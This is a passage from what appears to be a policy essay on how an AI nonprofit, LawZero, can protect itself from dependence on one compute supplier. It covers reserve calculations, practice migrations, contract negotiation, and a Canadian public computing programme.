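LawZero's assumed budget comes to $4.2 million a month. If one supplier provides half of it, emergency capacity costs twice the normal price, a replacement takes four months and adapting the software costs $2 million, then 30 days' notice calls for a reserve of

0.5 × 4.2 × 1 × (4 − 1) + 2 = $8.3 million

With four months' notice, the lab would need only the $2 million. The longer notice period therefore reduces the reserve it needs by up to $6.3 million, which gives the lab an idea of how much it could pay for the clause. With a single supplier and 30 days' notice, it would need $14.6 million.

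These figures are guesses until the lab has tried to move. A practice move could go like this:

1. Staff copy a recent checkpoint and some of the training data to another supplier.
2. Engineers who didn't build the original system set it up from the written instructions.
3. They continue the training run for a day and compare the results with the original.
4. They repeat the guardrail's safety tests, because small numerical differences between chips could change an answer close to the threshold.
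5. They record the time and cost, and the lab adjusts its reserve.

Using 256 GPUs for a day at $2.50 per GPU-hour costs about $15,000, plus the engineers' time, so a lab could afford to do this twice a year. The board should see the results and approve any exception to the limit on one supplier's share. LawZero has already assigned compute strategy and fundraising priorities to its board, so the same people are in charge of judging how much independence it would lose by accepting a donor's credits.

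### When the lab can't insist

A lab that spends $5 million a year with a company the size of AWS will probably have to accept most of the standard terms, because negotiating them could cost the supplier more in legal fees than it would earn from the contract. The lab can hold its own encryption keys, keep a second copy of its data, rent by the month and build a reserve without anyone's permission, so it should save its negotiating effort for protections it can't provide itself. It can't undo a licence, so it should reject an offer that requires one for its most capable model.

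Smaller suppliers have more reason to negotiate. LawZero's 2,300 GPUs would hardly matter to Google but could be an important order for a regional data centre company. But a small supplier is also more likely to go bankrupt, and then even a generous notice clause may not help. In that case, the second copy and the practice moves matter more than the contract.

Several nonprofits could also negotiate together, or ask a government to negotiate for them. According to its *Program guide*, Canada's industry department (ISED) is offering up to about C$890 million over seven fiscal years to build and run a public AI computing system, which must be in Canada and under Canadian governance. The department could require the operator to give research users fair notice, their own encryption keys and time to retrieve their data. It has far more bargaining power before it awards the money than any single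 lab will have when applying for time on the system.
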